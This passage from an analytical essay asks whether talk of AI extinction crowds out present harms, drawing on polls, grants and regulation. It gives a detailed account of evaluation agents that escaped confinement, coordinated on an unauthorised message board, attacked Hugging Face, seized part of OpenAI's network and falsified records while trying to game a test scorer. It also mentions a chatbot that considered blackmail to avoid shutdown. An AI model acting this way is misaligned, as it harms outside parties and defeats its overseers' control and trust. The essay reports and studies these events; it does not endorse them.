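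| Twitter followers | AI ethics advocates gained followers at least as fast as before | Followers don't vote on budgets |
| Grants | Two large foundations went on funding AI ethics groups | Foundations take months to decide |
| Environmental movement | Rich countries took up climate change after they had begun to control air pollution | A different subject with a different history |

The search data are the most detailed. For 14 topics, people and organisations, the researcher estimated how much searches changed when searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation (a measure of their usual variation), after allowing for general interest in AI. Ten of the 14 estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Two were clearly positive, including a rise of 0.3 standard deviations for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The other two were negative,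 with searches for "AI ethics" falling by 0.1 standard deviations and searches for copyright by 0.3.

The result for copyright depends heavily on the method. Searches for it rose by 1.3 standard deviations after the spring, more than for anything else on the list, yet the statistical model estimates that it lost the most. Both results could be right if something else, such as lawsuits over training data, pushed copyright searches up while talk of extinction held them back a little. But the model assumes that no hidden cause affects both kinds of search, and the researcher admitted that this is probably false.

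The grants are easier to interpret, and they make a collapse in funding seem unlikely. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $0.57 million over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. Its grant to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two, or about 65% more per year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies also promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

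Together, these indicators make a large absolute loss of attention in 2023 unlikely. They are weaker evidence on whether extinction crowded out other topics in relative terms, since interest in it had grown from almost nothing and its share of attention must have risen. The researcher treated the British summit as some evidence of relative crowding out, though an international meeting has reason to focus on dangers that cross borders. None of the search terms covered drift or gradual disempowerment, and "algorithmic bias" is only loosely related to correlated error.

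### Did talk of extinction weaken regulation?

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that rogue-AI imagery draws attention away from existing harms. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that follows automated decision-making in Europe. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, he writes, while AI executives shift attention to a future catastrophe, relying more on the images of *Terminator* and *The Matrix* than on facts. He says this makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and lets the companies present themselves as the only people able to control what they have built.

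Kayser-Bril's evidence is mainly a sequence of events. American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 listed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the wording of the CAIS statement, and seconds later she praised the voluntary rules AI companies had drawn up in America. Kayser-Bril adds that she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, and that none of the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 paused.

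The documents show that extinction entered official language quickly. They are weaker evidence that talk of extinction led to lighter rules, because von der Leyen may have had other reasons to want those, including competition with America. Biden's executive order came a month after her speech and combined new duties for AI developers with sections on present harms, so if talk of extinction weakens regulation, it evidently doesn't do so everywhere. Kayser-Bril doubts that the companies agreed on the strategy in a secret meeting. He thinks they saw that the story worked, and that politicians and journalists found it easier to relate to than statistical bias. That last point is about attention, and it would apply even more to correlated error, which is more statistical still.

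By the spring of 2026, campaigners were paying to spread the story. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April that all the videos on the channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group, had drawn a combined total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One video that the group paid an established YouTube creator to make drew 1.6 million. Another creator, Drew Spartz, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", then reached 10 million views.

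These are good measures of what people clicked on, but not of what they went on to worry about. Both of Spartz's titles have a machine villain, so the change suggests that a worse crime attracts viewers, not that a villain does. Merve Hickok, who runs a group that promotes fair and accountable AI, told the newspaper that the money had polarised the field just when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention. She was describing policymakers' reactions, which view counts can't measure.

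### One break-in, two accounts

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. On 8 July some of them set up an unauthorised message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. The investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control.

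The agents obtained some private data, passwords and other credentials. Over the following week, agents also took control of part of OpenAI's research network. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its customers' data were not affected.

The break-ins are easy to tell as a story about rogue machines, since no human told the agents to do what they did. They escaped from where OpenAI had confined them, found one another and attacked a company that had no part in the test. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some falsified small parts of their own records, and some noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway.

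The same reports also support a story about an industrial accident. Some of the test tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also run the test without many of the safeguards it applies to products. In late May, its staff had seen agents using a message board, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know what that meant.

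OpenAI later found that the instructions and software surrounding its public ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to break into computer systems during the test by a factor of more than 100. This favours the accident story but doesn't rule out the rogue one. If 1,000 of every 100,000 agents attempted a break-in without these safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would still leave ten, and in July a handful of agents was enough to start a message board that hundreds joined.

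#### A mistake that hundreds of agents shared

The attack was unnecessary. Many agents had already found the answer they needed by cheating, but they continued because a published paper about the test had led them to believe that its automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of the effort against Hugging Face went into learning how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the agents could have handed in their answers and passed.

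This is close to correlated error. Many copies of the same few models read the same document and drew the same false conclusion, which then spread to others through the message board. Five independent agents would probably not all have made the mistake, or at least would not have acted on it together. The case differs from the hiring example because the agents communicated, which job screeners don't normally do.

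The story also includes some drift. In May an agent left a note asking whether anyone had a missing file. During the same months, one model's training rewarded increasingly elaborate forms of cheating, and unauthorised messages between agents became more common. These events only partly fit the definition of drift, because several of the steps were plain rule breaches that somebody could have recognised at the time.

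The attack wasn't a purely agentless failure either, because although no person intended it, the agents that entered Hugging Face's servers were trying to enter them. They don't seem to have wanted to hurt anyone. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a shorter summary of the findings, calls the attack an offshoot of the agents' attempts to cheat and reports that they seldom seemed motivated to deceive humans. The rogue story explains what the agents did once they had started, but the accident story better explains how they got into a position to do it.

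The two accounts also rest on different sources. OpenAI asked the outside investigators to study the agents' behaviour and reasoning over a few days in July, but not to assess its safeguards or its response to the warnings. Outsiders have therefore confirmed much of the rogue account, while most of the evidence about impaired oversight comes from OpenAI itself, including its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they had six days on OpenAI's premises, relied on often unreliable AI to read more than a thousand very long records, and allowed the company to remove confidential details.

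### How the company, the investigators and the headlines described it

OpenAI at first gave neither account. Its first public statement, OpenAI (2026), appeared on 21 July under a title about working with Hugging Face on a "security incident during model evaluation". That wording fits poorly with Thickstun's suggestion that frightening stories suit a company that needs to raise money. In a much more dramatic post on 26 August, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote of actions "that no human directed". The same post listed the company's own missing safeguards and missed signals. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

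The investigators avoided both labels. They described what the agents did and the reasons the agents gave, in more detail than would fit in a headline.

Journalists described the incident differently, sometimes within one publication. In July, Fortune (2026) explained that the AI was "just completing a task" and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In August, Fortune (2026) referred to "the rogue AI incident". The programmer Willison (2026) called the attack accidental in his title, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Other headlines blamed people. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) opens with the warnings that the company had failed to act on, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), written for security professionals,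 similarly emphasizes human failure.

The stories about escaped machines came in July, and those about OpenAI's management came after the company's report in August, though this order is based on a few headlines rather than a count of coverage. A gap in a company's monitoring would not normally make national news. This one did because machines had already attacked somebody, so the rogue-AI story may have led reporters to cover the duller one about management.

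The less dramatic story, "OpenAI ignored warnings", still had a villain, but it was a company instead of a machine. People in the Seismic Foundation's focus groups similarly blamed "the tech bros" for a general loss of control. It seems the warnings failed to reach the right people, more than that anyone decided to ignore them, though OpenAI has an interest in describing it that way.

The Hugging Face attack was the best documented of many cases. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had disclosed agents escaping their test environments to cheat, and that METR had recorded dozens more incidents of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. Because the incidents occurred at competing firms, they are hard to blame on one bad laboratory. They could come from training methods the firms share, which would make the misbehaviour another correlated error, though The Decoder's article doesn't establish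 the cause.

### Polls before and after July

None of the polls published since July shows worry about jobs or other AI harms falling as worry about rogue AI grew. But they are poorly suited to detecting a fall, and worry was already growing before the attack:

| Poll | What Americans said | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
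| Pew | AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Pew | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |

Nearly eight in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, according to Semafor's report on a survey by Gallup and Bentley University (Gallup, 2026). Gallup published the results at the end of July, but polls of this kind usually take place weeks before publication, so people may have answered before the break-in.

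Pew Research Center (2026) published its survey in August but had questioned people between 22 and 28 June, before the attack, so sorting polls by publication date would wrongly count it as a post-attack poll. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026) introduces the findings with a remark about AI "escaping testing and wreaking havoc". If the remark refers to the Hugging Face attack, Pew's respondents can't have had that event in mind.

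#### Extinction

In September, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compared new answers with those from 2023. Concern that AI could end humanity had risen from 42% to 61% among liberals, while among conservatives it had gone from 45% to 44%. Some of the rise may have come before the break-in, which happened near the end of those three years, because YouGov (2025) had already found this concern growing in the middle of 2025.

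It's also odd that an attack on a technology company would worry only one side of politics. President Trump's opposition to slowing AI down may have led his supporters to play down the danger and his opponents to stress it. Or many conservatives may not have heard the news. In the Engagious focus groups, conservatives were alarmed by the break-in once they heard about it.

Politico's poll of 2,064 adults, taken on 13–15 September, found the left and the right closer together. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. On the left, 72% gave one of these three answers, compared with 61% on the right. These results don't show a rise from the 27% of voters who had called extinction likely in the poll that Jain reported, because a person can see a "moderate risk" of something they think unlikely.

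The September polls also cannot separate the effect of the break-in from the effect of warnings made around the same time. Several current and former Anthropic employees had just warned that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for slower development. YouGov's British article, *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, introduces its results as a response to that week's warnings. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from a survey on 18–21 September, found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, but those figures do not separate one risk from another.

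#### Control and jobs in one poll

The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), published in October, reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. After three months of news about escaped agents, about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

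The nearest earlier figures come from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025. Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited* reports that 71% worried about permanent job losses and 67% about consequences beyond our control. Jobs and control were therefore about level a year earlier too, as we'd expect if the break-in had changed neither share by much. The comparison is loose because one poll asked about worry and the other about what the government should do, and people can give eight tasks the highest rating without having to choose between them. "Consequences beyond our control" might also describe either a machine that resists or a society that can't change course.

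Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that people relate to *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". But his main concern was losing his job, and he imagined self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. Another person worried that AI would be overused, leave people with fewer personal connections and make them lazy. Respondents had described this sort of drift to Pew the year before, and some people were still worried about it after the news about rogue agents.

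One earlier case looks more like crowding out. YouGov found that between March and mid-2025, concern about extinction rose while fewer Americans expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry. But the share of people who were very concerned about other specific effects of AI also rose slightly, and people can expect fewer job cuts without caring less about them. Quinnipiac's figures moved in the opposite direction over the following months.

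Concern about misinformation and privacy was also so common before the break-in that a later poll could hardly show that the break-in had raised it. When YouGov asked Americans about technology in general in March 2026, 84% were concerned about misinformation, 83% about privacy and 41% about the end of humanity.

### What companies and politicians did next

Any remedy mismatch should show up here. The table sorts the main responses by what they could do about each kind of failure:

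| Response | Against a rogue agent | Against agentless failure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: stronger isolation and less internet access during tests | Yes | Little |
| OpenAI: monitoring of models' reasoning, with alerts to staff | Yes | Partly, as it can catch a mistake spreading between agents |
| OpenAI: clear rules on who responds to a warning and who can stop a test | Yes | Yes, inside the company |
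| OpenAI: training agents to stop at impossible tasks and distrust one another's orders | Yes | Partly, as fewer agents would copy an error |
| METR: records of incidents and independent investigations | Yes | Yes, if they cover the organisation as well as the AI |
| A pause or slower development | Buys time | Buys time, but existing systems continue to spread |
| Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence | Yes | Little effect on systems already in use |
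| White House accord | Depends on the auditors | Depends on the auditors |

OpenAI's measures are the most balanced of these, probably because it found both kinds of cause in its own inquiry. Under its rule for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This helps against both a scheming machine and a message that sits unread for six weeks. The company had also paused some training of its latest models, at what it called significant cost.

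METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let outsiders investigate the most serious ones. According to The Decoder, investigators would mainly ask which "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Questions about training and deployment leave room for broken tasks and missing safeguards, but the focus on motives could narrow an inquiry to the machine, as happened in August, when outsiders examined the agents but not the management.

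Politicians concentrated on the speed and power of AI. Sanders proposed his ban in September, and Trump rejected it because he wanted America to lead the race. In the Politico poll, 48% of people favoured a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The auditor could look for hidden aims, for errors that several products share, or for neither. How much the accord helps with failures that have no villain will depend on which of these the companies ask for.

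All these measures apply to the companies that build AI. Correlated error and gradual disempowerment mostly arise among the organisations that use it, such as the five employers with identical screeners or a tax office that has dismissed its staff. An auditor inside OpenAI wouldn't see them. Kulveit and colleagues wanted somebody to track how much influence people keep over the economy and the state, and none of the measures in the table would do that.

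The public's other priority, protecting workers, comes closer to addressing gradual disempowerment. Eight in ten Americans already call it very or extremely important, and their support doesn't depend on rogue-AI imagery. People who want the government to protect workers are probably thinking of wages, but in the argument about gradual disempowerment, human labour is also one of the main reasons companies and states have to take notice of people at all. A policy that kept people in work would preserve some of that influence, even if the politicians who passed it had never heard of gradual disempowerment.
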